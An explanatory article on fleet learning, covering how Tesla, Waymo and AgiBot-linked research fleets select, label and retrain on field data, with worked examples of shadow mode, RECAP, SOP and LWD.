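# Fleet learning: updating deployed robots and vehicles from their own field data

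## What a fleet learning loop is

Fleet learning improves the software of robots and vehicles using data they collect in the field. The machines record what happens while they work and send part of the recordings to a central computing system. There the operator retrains one shared model on the pooled recordings and sends it back to every machine, and the machines keep working and recording with the new model. This cycle is the fleet learning loop, which companies and researchers also call a data flywheel. Waymo, whose driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles, runs a version of it, and in 2026 several research groups have published results from fleets of 10 to 96 robots.

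### The basic terms

A policy is the learned model that turns a robot's sensor readings and instructions into actions. Training adjusts the model's numerical parameters, called weights, until the movements it produces tend to work. Nobody writes down a rule such as "grip the carton just below the middle". The policy that Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained on 16 two-armed robots in *Learning while Deploying* has more than two billion weights, which is one reason an engineer cannot correct the grip by editing them by hand.

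That policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which outputs robot movements and is built on a pretrained vision and language model. It takes in camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and a sentence such as "put the milk in the cooler". It returns a short sequence of movements, the robot carries them out, and the model computes the next sequence from new images.

Self-driving cars differ in how much of the driving a single network does. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" networks, which turn raw sensor data into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo told Axios that pure end-to-end systems do not meet its safety standards. Its cars have separate software that checks each path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law. Companies therefore usually send more than a policy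 to their machines in the field, and a release is a specific version of the policy and its surrounding software that they send.

Robot researchers count experience in episodes, each of which is one complete attempt at a task, ending in success, failure or a time limit. Driving has no such clear boundaries, so vehicle companies work with extracts from long recordings. An intervention is when a human takes over from the policy, usually because something is about to go wrong. This rescues the attempt and leaves a recording of the corrected action, from which the policy can learn.

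### The five steps

For example, fifty identical robots might restock the coolers of fifty supermarkets, one in each, all running version 7 of the same policy. A supplier introduces a taller juice carton with a slippery coating, and the robots grip it too high and drop one in twenty. Each robot handles four of these cartons a day, so the fleet drops ten a day, but any one shop sees a drop only about every five days, and its staff might think it was bad luck.

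The first step is to act: the robots do their ordinary work and record images, joint positions and movements. Most of the tall cartons reach the shelf, but some fall. Occasionally a remote operator sees the grip going wrong, takes over and lifts the carton from lower down. The robot records this intervention too.

Next the robots select data and upload it. Uploading everything takes a lot of bandwidth. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which describes a fleet of 96 robots, one complete episode of packing a phone came to 1.58 gigabytes, and each robot sent one about every four minutes. That is roughly 24 gigabytes per hour for each robot and 2.3 terabytes per hour for the whole fleet. The experiment had a 30-gigabit line, but fifty supermarkets on ordinary connections and cars on a mobile network lack that capacity, so a machine in the field needs a trigger, which is a rule that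 marks some moments as worth uploading. For the cartons, the rule might be to send every failed episode, every intervention and a small random sample of successes.

The next step is labelling. Camera footage of a falling carton isn't automatically marked as a failed attempt, so a person or a program has to label it. In the 96-robot experiment, human operators marked each episode as a success or a failure, while Waymo uses automatic labelling models. A success or failure label doesn't show which grip would have held. That information has to come from an intervention, or from a robot in another shop that happened to grip the same kind of carton lower and got it onto the shelf.

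In the fourth step, the central learner retrains the policy so that it is more likely to grip low when the camera shows a tall, shiny carton. The learner normally mixes the new recordings with older ones, because a policy trained only on juice cartons could get worse at yoghurt pots. When a later release fails at something an earlier one did correctly, the failure is called a regression.

Finally, the operator releases version 8 to all fifty robots, so even those in shops that have never stocked the tall carton get the new grip.

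Waymo describes nearly the same cycle in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). It uses automated systems and rider feedback to find driving that could be better, extracts the relevant data, labels it with automatic labellers and retrains its models. It then validates the result in simulation and, after that, through its safety framework. The supermarket story did not include these two checks between retraining and release. Whether a fleet learning loop is safe to run depends largely on how many problems these checks catch.

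### The loop in symbols

Write $\pi_k$ for version $k$ of the policy and $N$ for the number of machines. While machine $i$ runs $\pi_k$ it contributes recordings $D_k^i$. One turn of the loop is then

$$D_k = D_k^1 \cup D_k^2 \cup \dots \cup D_k^N$$

$$\pi_{k+1} = \mathrm{Train}(\pi_k, D_k)$$

$$\pi^i \leftarrow \pi_{k+1} \quad \text{for every machine } i = 1, \dots, N$$

Policy $k$ produces dataset $D_k$, training on $D_k$ gives policy $k+1$, and policy $k+1$ replaces policy $k$ on all $N$ machines. The notation follows *SOP* (2026), a paper from the robot maker AgiBot, where "Train" means choosing the weights that minimise the policy's average error over the situations and actions in $D_k$. The error depends on the learning method, and might be the distance from what a human did or a score derived from whether the episode succeeded.

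These three lines simplify what happens in real fleets. The learner usually uses older data as well as $D_k$, as in the carton example. The machines also do not all switch versions at once. In the 96-robot experiment, robots could be running different versions during learning, so the system recorded which version had computed each action.

The subscript on $D_k$ indicates which version of the policy produced the dataset. Each version affects the data from which the next one learns. For example, a robot that has learned to grip low will hardly ever record a high grip again.

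### What people confuse with it

Fleet learning differs from each robot learning alone on its own hardware. In that case, machine $i$ would train $\pi^i$ on $D^i$ alone, and after a month there would be $N$ different policies. The shop with many tall cartons would have a robot that handles them well, but the other shops would gain nothing from it. They would also be safe from anything that robot learned wrong. Home thermostats that learn one household's habits work roughly this way, which makes sense because habits differ between households. It makes less sense for cartons, which are the same everywhere.

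Over-the-air updates are also confused with fleet learning. An over-the-air update is a release that a machine installs through a wireless network, without a visit to a workshop. The term describes how a change is delivered, not how it was made. As late as 2017, hard-coded rules governed most autonomous driving systems, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, and a programmer can rewrite a rule without any recordings from the field. An owner sees the car behave differently after either kind of update. The difference is whether the new behaviour came from somebody's edit or from a training run on the fleet's own data.

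An early system called fleet learning falls between the two. In 2016 Tesla wanted its cars to brake on radar alone, but on radar an overhead sign or a bridge can look like an obstacle in the road. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016) reproduced Tesla's description of its solution. At first the cars would take no action on such objects and only record their locations. Each car's computer would compare when it would have braked with what the driver did, and upload the comparison. Once several cars had driven safely past an object, Tesla would add its location to a list of harmless places. Fortune (2016) also reported that the cars would not behave differently at first.

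Tesla's 2016 scheme pooled data uploaded by its cars and had a kind of label, supplied by drivers who did not brake. But it involved no retraining, so by the definition used here it was a shared map that the fleet kept up to date, rather than a fleet learning loop. It produced a list of locations, which helped cars only at the bridges on that list. A retrained policy would be expected to carry over to bridges that look similar, rightly or wrongly.

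A third thing distinct from the loop is a fleet that a company runs only to collect data. Human drivers or operators control the machines, so the recordings show competent people at work. Waymo relied heavily on manual driving data in its earlier years, but Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that its fully autonomous mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage. Manual data can be excellent, but it contains few of the policy's own mistakes, because the policy was not in control. For example, if an operator always grips cartons low and they never slip, the recordings won't show a robot how to recover when a carton does.

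One experiment in *SOP* measures this. The researchers gave a policy pretrained on half of their data 80 more hours of human demonstrations, which raised its success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%. Three hours in the loop, with the robots acting under the policy and people intervening, raised the success rate of the same kind of policy from 57.1% to 80.0%. These are the developers' own figures for one starting policy, and the three hours are probably clock time for a small fleet, perhaps twelve robot-hours if all four robots in that part of the study were running. Even so, the gap is wide enough that hours of demonstration and hours in the loop should not be treated as equivalent.

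### Two time scales

The notation has no clock in it, and people run the loop at very different speeds.

In research fleets, one turn of the loop can be short. AgiBot's robots fetch new weights within seconds to tens of seconds of publication and switch to them between episodes, so that no recording mixes two policies. A whole experiment lasts three hours. Wang and colleagues send out a new policy every 50 training steps during a four-hour session. The 96-robot system keeps the policy on cloud servers and sends movements to the robots, so a new version takes effect without any installation. One reason for this speed is that corrections lose value with delay. If a person corrects a high grip today and the policy changes next month, the robots spend the month dropping cartons and recording failures that the operator already knows about.

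Road vehicles receive numbered software releases. Tesla's first Autopilot, a set of driver-assistance features, reached customers as a software update in October 2015. Fortune (2015) reported that on 23 October Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that "Autopilot 1.01" was coming soon, with changes including better lane holding on poor roads and "improved fleet learning". Waymo describes two loops. The inner loop trains the driving model in simulation, at enormous volume and without the risk of a real collision. The outer loop starts from real driving: a separate model flags poor behaviour, the company generates better alternatives as training data, and the result is tested in the simulator. Waymo puts the new version on the road only after confirming "the absence of unreasonable risk" under its safety framework.

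The difference comes more from what happens between steps four and five than from computing power. In the training procedure that Wang and colleagues published, the learner deploys its latest policy every fixed number of steps, without testing it at that point. This is defensible in a laboratory, where people stand by to intervene and a bad policy does little harm, such as spilling tea. In a car, a bad policy could injure passengers, so the vehicle companies accept slower learning to have time to examine each version. A commercial robot fleet in shops or homes would have to choose an approach between these two, and the speed reported from a laboratory is a poor guide to how quickly such a fleet could responsibly update.

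### "They all learn it"

The idea reached the general public at the Autopilot launch in October 2015. When a reporter asked Musk what set Tesla's system apart from those of other carmakers, he answered that the whole fleet operates as a network. "When one car learns something, they all learn it," he said, adding that each driver becomes an "expert trainer" (Fehrenbacher, 2015, *How Tesla is ushering in the age of the learning car*). By December, Fortune (2015) was repeating the line without attributing it to him. The motoring magazine evo wrote that a Tesla parked in a garage benefits from the data as much as one on the motorway.

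The sentence is a fair summary of why pooling is attractive, but its first half is wrong because no single car learned anything in the system Tesla described. According to Fehrenbacher's own article, the cars sent data to the cloud, and Tesla trained its algorithms on the data, tested them and built them into upcoming software. The learning happened at Tesla, after people had decided what to collect and what to count as good driving. Calling every driver an expert trainer ignores the decision about what counts as good driving, since some drivers cut corners and a system that copies them will too.

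One car's experience isn't normally enough either. Tesla's list of harmless bridges required several cars to pass safely before an entry counted, and a training run weighs one recording against all the others. A single dropped carton may therefore lead to no improvement between version 7 and version 8.

"All" is also too broad. Only Teslas built in the previous year, about 60,000 cars by the company's count, had the necessary camera, radar and other sensors. Older cars could not contribute such data or use the result. Even equipped cars that had not yet installed a release would still be driving on the old one.

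The sentence's largest omission is that a wrong lesson spreads the same way. If the training data teach the policy to treat a real obstacle as harmless, every car that gets the new release will have that fault, including the parked car in evo's description. The cars can then make the same mistake in many places at once, which is called a correlated failure.

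## How vehicle fleets choose, upload and use driving data

Cars record far more data than anyone can send or store, so whether a fleet learns the right lessons depends first on which recordings reach the training set. The data engine is the part of the loop that selects field data to upload, labels it and turns it into training sets and tests. Tesla and Waymo have both described theirs. Most of the differences between the two arise because customers own and drive nearly all of Tesla's cars, while Waymo runs its own driverless fleet.

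### Choosing on the car

Tesla's fleet can produce about 500 years of driving data every day, according to *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026), a February talk by the head of the company's AI team. By comparison, the dataset behind Tesla's 2021 camera-only system held one million 10-second clips and took up 1.5 petabytes. Andrej Karpathy, who then ran Tesla's AI work, gave the dataset figures at a conference in June 2021, and TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) covers his talk in detail.

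By those figures, each clip is about 1.5 gigabytes. To upload everything at that quality, a car would need a steady connection of 1.2 gigabits per second, and the fleet would send about 2.4 billion gigabytes a day. The million clips total less than four months of driving, which the fleet accumulates in under a minute at the 2026 rate.

Most of this driving is uneventful, and Elluswamy called it a waste of resources to collect everything and filter it afterwards. Tesla's cars therefore do the first filtering themselves, using triggers. Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR '21* put the number of triggers at 221 in 2021. Some fired on contradictions, such as two cameras, or a camera and the radar, giving conflicting readings of an object. Others fired in situations engineers expected to be hard, such as driving into a tunnel or behind a car with something on its roof. The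 set took four months to develop. When an audience member asked whether software could write the triggers, Karpathy doubted it. He thought that a general rule would miss the particular ways a network fails, and that it takes a person to realise tunnels might be a problem.

Triggers for rare events are hard to write. Suppose engineers want clips of mattresses falling off cars, and a Tesla meets one every 100,000 hours of driving. The fleet drives about 4.4 million hours a day, so it would meet about 44 falling mattresses a day. If the trigger also fires by mistake once every 1,000 hours, perhaps at flapping tarpaulins, the cars upload about 4,400 useless clips a day, and about one clip in a hundred shows a mattress. A stricter trigger would upload fewer useless clips but would also miss some mattresses.

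In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) said Tesla now selects driving data using explicit triggers, small neural networks that look for specific scenarios, and constant comparison of the model's predictions with what happened. Electrek's *Tesla files patent for sourcing self-driving training data from its fleet* reported on an earlier patent application, with Karpathy as sole inventor, that describes how such a small network could work. The small network scores intermediate results from the larger network already running in the car, and the score determines whether the car transmits its sensor data. This needs little extra computing because the larger network has already done most of the processing. The design fits what Elluswamy described, but the patent application doesn't prove that customers' cars run it.

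### Shadow mode and the three-second check

A car can also test a model that is not yet good enough to drive. It runs the model in shadow mode, logging the outputs without acting on them. In 2021 Tesla ran its new camera-only network this way in customers' cars and compared its output with the older network's output, the radar data and the driver's behaviour.

For example, a network that predicts cut-ins might run in a customer's car as she drives in the middle lane of a motorway. At 10:00:00, it predicts that a van in the next lane will move in front of her within three seconds. The computer stores the prediction but does not brake. At 10:00:03, a program checks whether the van is in front of her. Nobody has to label the clip, because the later frames show whether the prediction was correct.

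Suppose the network predicts 10,000 cut-ins in one week, of which 8,500 happen, and another 2,000 happen that it didn't predict. Then 85% of its predictions are correct, and it predicts 81% of the cut-ins that happen (8,500 of 10,500). The cars upload the 1,500 false alarms and the 2,000 misses, but not the 8,500 correct predictions. Engineers might find that many of the vans the network missed never signalled, and write a trigger to collect more cases like those.

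Even this check can mislabel a prediction. If the driver notices the van edging over and speeds up to close the gap, the van stays in its lane and the program records a false alarm, though the van might well have cut in if she had held her speed.

The flaw is more serious when engineers want to judge an action. Suppose the network would have braked hard at 10:00:00 and the driver did not. Shadow mode records the disagreement, but the recording can't show whether the lorry behind would have stopped in time, because the car never braked. Write $s_t$ for the traffic situation at time $t$ and $a_t$ for what the car does. The recording is a sample from

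$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t^{\text{driver}})$$

whereas judging the network requires

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t^{\text{model}})$$

When the software's chosen action differs from the driver's, the log contains no data on what would have happened if the vehicle had taken the software's action. The disagreement also doesn't establish which action was right, since the driver may have been looking at her phone.

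Shadow mode also hides small errors that add up. A network that steers two centimetres too far left every second would be 40 centimetres off after 20 seconds. But because a human keeps the car centred, the network starts each second from a good position, and the log never shows a difference of more than two centimetres. Elluswamy warned in 2025 of the same gap: a model trained on drivers' data can do very well when compared with recordings and still drive poorly. Waymo similarly objects that replayed traffic doesn't respond to the simulated car, and concludes that a useful simulation has to let the surrounding traffic react.

 

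### Labelling with hindsight

Once a clip reaches the servers, the labelling software does not have to run in real time. In 2021 Tesla wanted to label the position and speed of every object in view. It ran networks too large and slow for a car through each clip forwards and backwards, checked the results against radar readings, and had people correct the remaining errors. The labelled data would let Tesla stop using radar.

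The main advantage is that the software can look ahead. A patent by Bauch, Elluswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Generating ground truth for machine learning from time series elements*, covers the idea of setting the correct answer for one moment from a whole series of them. Suppose the car in front brakes at 8 metres per second squared. A computer on the road knows only where that car has been. If it divides the distance covered in the last half second by half a second, it gets an average that is 2 metres per second too high, or about 7 km/h. Offline, software can use the positions on both sides of the moment:

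$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{x_{t+\Delta} - x_{t-\Delta}}{2\Delta}$$

Here $x$ is the car's position and $\Delta$ is half a second. If the braking is steady, this estimate is exact. Real systems use better methods than either of these, but later frames improve them for the same reason. Later frames also help with a pedestrian who disappears behind a parked lorry, since she usually reappears on the other side.

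The finished dataset contained six billion labelled objects, or 6,000 per clip. According to Shapiro, in *Tesla Unveils Top AV Training Supercomputer Powered by NVIDIA A100 GPUs*, the cameras recorded 36 frames per second. If Tesla counted each object again in every frame, there were about 17 objects per frame, and a lorry in view for ten seconds would count as 360 objects.

Karpathy did not say how much human correction this took. Electrek's *Tesla releases new footage of auto labeling tool for its self-driving effort* mentioned reports that Tesla had hired thousands of labellers, so "automatic" labelling still involved many people, and any mistakes they missed went into training.

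### From failure to test to release

According to Dynamically Typed, engineers then turn the wrong predictions into unit tests, which are small automatic checks for later versions, add similar examples to the dataset and retrain. In the cut-in case, the missed van becomes a test, and a trigger gathers a few hundred other vans that never signalled. The training examples need to be other vans because a network trained on the test clip could pass by memorising it.

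Tesla repeated this cycle seven times, each time putting the retrained network back into shadow mode. If all seven rounds fell within the four months of trigger development, each would have taken two or three weeks, but neither TechTalks nor Dynamically Typed gives their dates. Shapiro, writing for the chipmaker Nvidia, claimed that the network runs through the collected scenarios until it "operates without a mistake". At most, this can mean that it makes no mistakes on those scenarios, and the next round of shadow mode is meant to find others where it fails.

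Tesla has since moved to an end-to-end network. Object positions are now side outputs, which engineers use for debugging. The correct answer in training is what a human driver did, or whatever earns the highest reward, so the data engine has to find good driving as well as unusual scenes. It also has to find clips that keep the network from learning coincidences. Elluswamy estimates that 30 seconds of input is roughly two billion tokens, the units in which a network processes data. The network must turn these into two numbers, for steering and acceleration. In the June 2026 version of *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, he gives the example of a network that brakes because tree branches are shaking. Clips in which branches shake and nobody brakes would help correct that.

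The same recordings also train a simulator. The policy computes an action from a situation, $a_t = \pi(s_t)$, and the simulator computes the next situation from both, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. Any driving, even bad driving, can be used to train $f$, because it only has to learn how situations change after actions. Engineers then run the two networks in turn, so the simulated traffic can respond to the policy's actions. This partly makes up for shadow mode, in which real traffic can't respond to those actions, although the simulated response is itself a prediction and could be wrong.

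In his February talk, Elluswamy described a case where a Tesla passed close to a pedestrian walking a dog and the driver intervened. Tesla reran the scene in simulation with a newer policy, which kept further away. The simulation left out a stop sign, which he said was not important. That is plausible here, but at a junction the same omission would make the test invalid, so somebody has to check what each simulation leaves out.

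### Waymo's Critic

Waymo uses a model it calls the Critic for much of its data selection. The Critic scans driving logs, which cover millions of road miles a week, and flags faults from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking. According to Waymo, large "teacher" versions of the Critic are used to train smaller "student" versions that are efficient enough to run at this scale. The teachers are also used to help build the test sets.

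Flagged clips from driverless cars contain no human corrections, so Waymo generates the better manoeuvre itself. Waymo (2026) introduced a simulator that can start from a real event, such as meeting a vehicle travelling the wrong way, and continue it with generated camera and lidar images (lidar measures distance with laser pulses), so that the simulated car can respond differently from the real one.

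Waymo warns that without a strong Critic, the driving model risks "grading its own homework". But Waymo builds the driving model, the simulator and the Critic from the same underlying model. If that model misinterprets a police officer's hand signal, the car may respond wrongly, the simulator may reproduce the error and the Critic may miss it. Rider feedback and the expert judgement in Waymo's safety process offer some protection, because neither comes from the shared model.

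### What each fleet can learn from

Tesla's strength is the number of cars it can collect data from. By Elluswamy's count, its self-driving software was in 1.3 million vehicles by June 2026, and the company also gathers clips while customers drive manually. In a fleet that size, events that are rare for any one car, such as a skid on a wet motorway, happen every day.

Its drivers' interventions supply corrections, but they also cut the policy's attempts short. After the driver steered away from the dog walker, nobody could find out whether the car would have moved over by itself. Waymo rightly argues that driving without a human reveals situations that a supervisor would keep from developing, but it also leaves no one in the seat to prevent a mistake.

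Drivers also choose when to use the system. Tesla's *Article 39* data page says that lighting, heavy traffic and roadworks may affect this choice. If drivers take over before difficult junctions, the fleet will record fewer examples of the policy attempting them.

The two companies differ less than they used to. Tesla had driverless robotaxis in Austin, Houston and Dallas by June 2026, and it also runs Fleet Validation Vehicles to collect camera and sensor data.

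Neither of Waymo's posts gives the time between releases or the amount of data each car uploads, so they can't be used to rank fleets by update speed. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla's software version 13.2 followed the 12.5 series within about half a year, and that highway miles per critical intervention rose from 85 to 724. Drivers volunteered the mileage figures, which are therefore weak evidence of how much retraining improved the software.

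### Company accounts and outside guesses

Much of what people believe about these systems began as inference. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019) says its writer had spent years before Tesla's April 2019 investor event asking experts how much the company used shadow mode. Musk then told him that the network was watching and learning both when Autopilot was on and when it was off. That did not establish which clips the cars sent or how often.

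Company accounts are also selective. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, presented Waymo's disclosure of its architecture as an attempt to build trust after deadly incidents involving pets. No outside auditor has verified the descriptions in Waymo's posts or Elluswamy's talks, but they are still better evidence than guesses about the design. For example, *Waymo AI*, a personal write-up of the 2025 post, said the separate software that checks each planned path was "presumably not learned". In August 2026, Waymo described that software as AI-based.

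## How fleets of manipulation robots retrain a shared policy

A car company can often learn from what a human driver did. A robot arm usually works without a human operator, so when it drops a carton, the recording shows the failure but no better movement to copy. Fleet designers have to decide how the training algorithm should handle such episodes.

Three systems from 2026 retrain a shared policy in different ways, and AgiBot was involved in all of them. Scalable Online Post-training (SOP) appeared in January, Learning While Deploying (LWD) in May and Collective Experience Learning (CEL) in October. Each starts from a pretrained vision-language-action (VLA) model and runs it on AgiBot's two-armed robots, which have one camera on the head and one on each wrist. The teams overlap and each tested its own system, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent laboratories.

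### What "deployment" means in these papers

The robots that the papers describe as deployed were not working for paying customers, but repeating set tasks while people looked after them. LWD's robots restocked groceries, brewed tea, mixed cocktails, made fruit juice and packed shoes. In the largest CEL run, 96 robots at a single site each had to put a phone, its case, a manual, a cable and a charger into a box and close the lid. Operators labelled the episodes, put the objects back for the next attempt and watched for danger.

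*Learning from Fleet Experience* reports that that run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30, with an hour's break for lunch, and produced 9,834 episodes. Outside the break, an average of 65 of the 96 robots were moving at any moment. Faults took up 1.3% of robot time, so most of the idle time was presumably spent waiting for people to reset scenes. *SOP* excludes reset time from its throughput figures. A shop estimating how much work such a fleet could do would have to add that time back or find a way to avoid it.

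A fault, such as a network failure or a computer running out of memory, interrupted the 96-robot fleet every 22 minutes on average. These faults had little effect because CEL restarts the affected robot and lets the others carry on. The researchers replayed the day's timings to estimate the effect of other designs. The fleet would have collected a third as many episodes if every policy update had waited for each robot to finish an episode, and 86% as many if all the robots had stopped for five minutes after every fault.

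### HG-DAgger and RECAP

The three projects all use or compare themselves with two earlier training methods.

In HG-DAgger (human-gated dataset aggregation), a person decides when to intervene, and the policy learns to copy the person's movements. Unlike ordinary demonstrations, these corrections start from positions the policy reached through its own errors.

The recordings still need cleaning. The policies output movements in one-second chunks of 30, and CEL's version of HG-DAgger trains the policy to imitate a chunk only if the person made all 30 movements. It also discards the start of each intervention, when people may hesitate or move the controls abruptly, and skips the samples on which the policy's error is largest. *Learning from Fleet Experience* acknowledges that a large error doesn't prove the person moved wrongly.

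RECAP can also learn from what the robots did by themselves, including their failures. It is a form of reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on the results of its actions. RECAP first trains a value function $V$, which predicts from the current situation $s$ how well the episode will turn out. It then computes an advantage for each chunk of movements, which measures how much the outlook improved while the robot made them. In the version that Wang and colleagues built, the advantage is

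$$A = R + V_{\text{after}} - V_{\text{before}}$$

where $R$ is the total reward during the chunk, and the other two terms are the predictions at its end and at its start. Suppose $V$ is 0.60 as a robot reaches for a tall carton. If it grips low and $V$ is 0.75 a second later, the chunk has an advantage of 0.15. If it grips high and $V$ falls to 0.45, the advantage is −0.15.

In this version, the learner marks the 30% of chunks with the highest advantages as good, along with all human corrections. It trains the policy on both good and bad chunks, with the mark as an extra input. When the policy controls a robot, it always receives the "good" mark. A chunk in which a robot drops a carton can therefore contribute to training without teaching the policy to drop cartons. RECAP normally works in rounds, in which the robots collect data, the learner retrains the policy offline, and the robots go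 back to work with the retrained policy.

### Mixing new recordings with old ones

SOP can run either method continuously. In the main experiment, four robots restocked groceries, three folded laundry and three assembled boxes, and data from all ten trained one shared policy for three hours. The robots uploaded each episode when it ended. The learner published new weights every 25 training steps, without testing them first, and the robots switched to them between episodes. To keep each update to about 780 megabytes, the learner froze the language part of the model and sent only the weights it had changed.

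To adapt quickly without losing older skills, SOP mixes new recordings with stored demonstrations. It gives every task equal weight and then sets the share of new data within each task by how badly the policy is doing on it:

$$\omega_{\text{on}} = \frac{e^{\alpha \ell_{\text{on}}}}{e^{\alpha \ell_{\text{on}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{off}}}}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{on}}$ and $\ell_{\text{off}}$ are the average training errors on new and stored data over the last 200 steps, and $\alpha$ is a number above 1 that favours new data. If $\alpha$ were 2 and the errors were 0.5 on new data and 0.3 on stored data, new data would make up about 67% of the samples for that task. SOP keeps this share between 20% and 80%, so training always uses both sources.

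With HG-DAgger, SOP reached success rates of 94% on groceries, 96% on laundry and 98% on boxes. The grocery tests used 40 products, but the robots would typically have practised with about 70% of them during the session, so only some of the objects were unfamiliar. SOP with RECAP did worse, most clearly on groceries. *SOP* suggests that it is hard to learn an accurate value function for so many products. SOP also trained the value function only before the session, which may have put RECAP at a disadvantage.

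### Judging each second of a long task

LWD was designed to make more use of failures. It stored 652.5 hours of data, about a third of it from unsuccessful attempts. The data included 188 hours of "play", in which operators deliberately explored ways for a task to go wrong. Such recordings are of little use in HG-DAgger, which trains by imitation, because the robot should not copy them.

LWD gives a reward of 1 when an episode succeeds and 0 otherwise. Brewing tea takes three to five minutes, or 180 to 300 one-second chunks, and a single reward at the end doesn't show which chunks mattered. LWD therefore trains a second network, the critic $Q(s,a)$, to estimate the chance that the episode will succeed if the robot makes movements $a$ in situation $s$, reduced slightly for each second that success takes.

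The learner trains the critic towards a target built from the situation one chunk later:

$$y = r_t + \gamma^H \, \mathrm{Quant}_\tau\big(V(s_{t+H})\big)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward during the chunk, $H$ is the chunk's length of 30 movements, and the discount $\gamma^H$ is about 0.997. Unlike RECAP's value function, $V$ is a distribution, over 201 possible values, of the critic's scores for the movements that robots and people have made in that situation. $\mathrm{Quant}_\tau$ gives the value that a fraction $\tau$ of those scores do not exceed.

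For example, suppose the stored data contain five ways of gripping a carton, and the critic scores them 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. Their average, 0.46, would be a fair forecast if the robot picked one of the five at random, but training is meant to teach it to choose the better grips. Taking the 0.9-quantile gives 0.9, the score of the best grip in the data. The learner could instead search all possible grips for the highest score, but a critic can badly overrate a movement that is not in its data.

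A high quantile is risky when the scores are uncertain, because the top one may be a mistake. LWD therefore lowers $\tau$ when the distribution is spread out:

$$\tau = \tau_{\text{base}} - 0.3\,\mathcal{H}$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is the distribution's entropy, a measure of spread that runs from 0 to 1. $\tau_{\text{base}}$ is 0.6 while LWD trains on stored data and 0.9 once the fleet is running. For the five grips, $\mathcal{H}$ is about 0.3, so $\tau$ is about 0.81 with the fleet running, and the target still uses the score of 0.9. While LWD trains on stored data, $\tau$ is about 0.51, and the target uses the more cautious score of 0.4.

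On stored data alone, the full method's advantage over a conventional value function, which predicts a single number, seems to come from adjusting $\tau$. The full method averaged 0.88 over the eight tasks, while the conventional function and a version of the method with $\tau$ fixed both averaged 0.84. Adjusting $\tau$ does require a distribution, but these results don't show that the distribution also helps by preserving rare successes that an average would blur, as Wang and colleagues claim. With the fleet running, the full method scored 0.91 on the long tasks and the conventional function scored 0.78, but that comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

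In the plotted example, the critic's estimates tracked progress on the task. During a successful tea episode, the most likely value rose steadily from about 0.4 to 1.0, while in a failed one it rose from 0.5 to 0.6 and stopped there.

### How the critic changes the policy

The critic only scores movements, so the learner needs a way to turn those scores into a better policy. LWD's policy generates movements by a method called flow matching. It starts from random numbers, one for each joint and gripper at each moment of the next second, and shifts them in small steps until they form a usable movement. To train it, the learner blends random numbers $a^0$ with a recorded movement $a^1$:

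$$a^w = (1-w)\,a^0 + w\,a^1, \qquad 0 \le w \le 1$$

The network sees the blend and the situation, and learns to predict the direction $a^1 - a^0$ that leads from noise to the movement.

The critic's gradient, $\nabla_a Q(s,a)$, gives the direction in which to change each joint command in a finished movement to raise its score. However, the policy produces the movement in many small steps, and tracing the gradient back through all of them to adjust the policy's weights takes a lot of computation and is unstable.

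LWD avoids this with adjoint matching. It keeps a frozen copy of the policy from before any reinforcement learning, and this copy generates a movement in a series of small steps. The learner computes the critic's gradient for the finished movement and propagates it back through those steps to get a correction for each one. It then trains the current policy to predict the frozen copy's shift plus the correction at each step, so each step becomes an ordinary prediction problem.

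In theory, the result is a policy that favours high-scoring movements but stays close to what the frozen copy $\pi_\beta$ would do:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$$

LWD sets $\lambda$ to 2. If the frozen copy was equally likely to choose a grip scored 0.9 and one scored 0.4, the ideal new policy would choose the better grip about 1.28 times as often as the other. The preference is slight, but the policy makes a choice like this every second, so small improvements can add up over a long task.

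### What LWD's scores measure

Wang and colleagues gave their 16 robots eight tasks, and each four-hour online session yielded about 60 robot-hours of data. About half of each training batch came from stored data and half from the new data. On the four long tasks, LWD averaged 0.91 after online training, up from 0.79 before it. The policy trained only on demonstrations scored 0.68, HG-DAgger 0.73, and RECAP 0.77.

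Human evaluators gave each step of a long task 1 point for a clean success, half a point for a flaw or a single retry, and nothing for failure, so these scores are not success rates. On a six-step task, a robot that always finishes but always needs one retry scores 0.92. So does a robot that does every step cleanly in half its runs and fails one step in the other half, although it finishes only half the time, which would matter a great deal to a café.

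The methods were close on the four grocery tasks, which are scored by plain success rate. LWD averaged 99%, HG-DAgger 96% and RECAP 95%. LWD's overall average of 0.95 combines the two kinds of score, so it can't be read as a success rate.

The methods also learned from different data. LWD used the failed attempts and the 188 hours of play, HG-DAgger used demonstrations and its own session, and RECAP used demonstrations and two rounds of about 60 robot-hours each. LWD's ability to use such varied data is an advantage, but the comparison cannot show how much of its lead came from the algorithm. LWD's rise from 0.79 to 0.91 is better evidence for the fleet learning loop, because both figures are for the same method, before and after the fleet hours.

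### Letting failures choose which successes to copy

SOP and LWD both had people ready to take over from the robots during learning. CEL needs them only at the start. Its policies had an average success rate of 36.3% over five tasks after training on demonstrations, and 81.0% after HG-DAgger. From then on, the robots learned only from their own movements.

The simplest way to retrain a shared policy is to store the successful episodes and train the policy to copy them. But a policy that already packs most phones correctly would spend nearly all its training on steps it has mastered, and successes alone are a biased sample of the fleet's work. CEL uses the failed episodes to identify which parts of the successful ones the policy should practice more.

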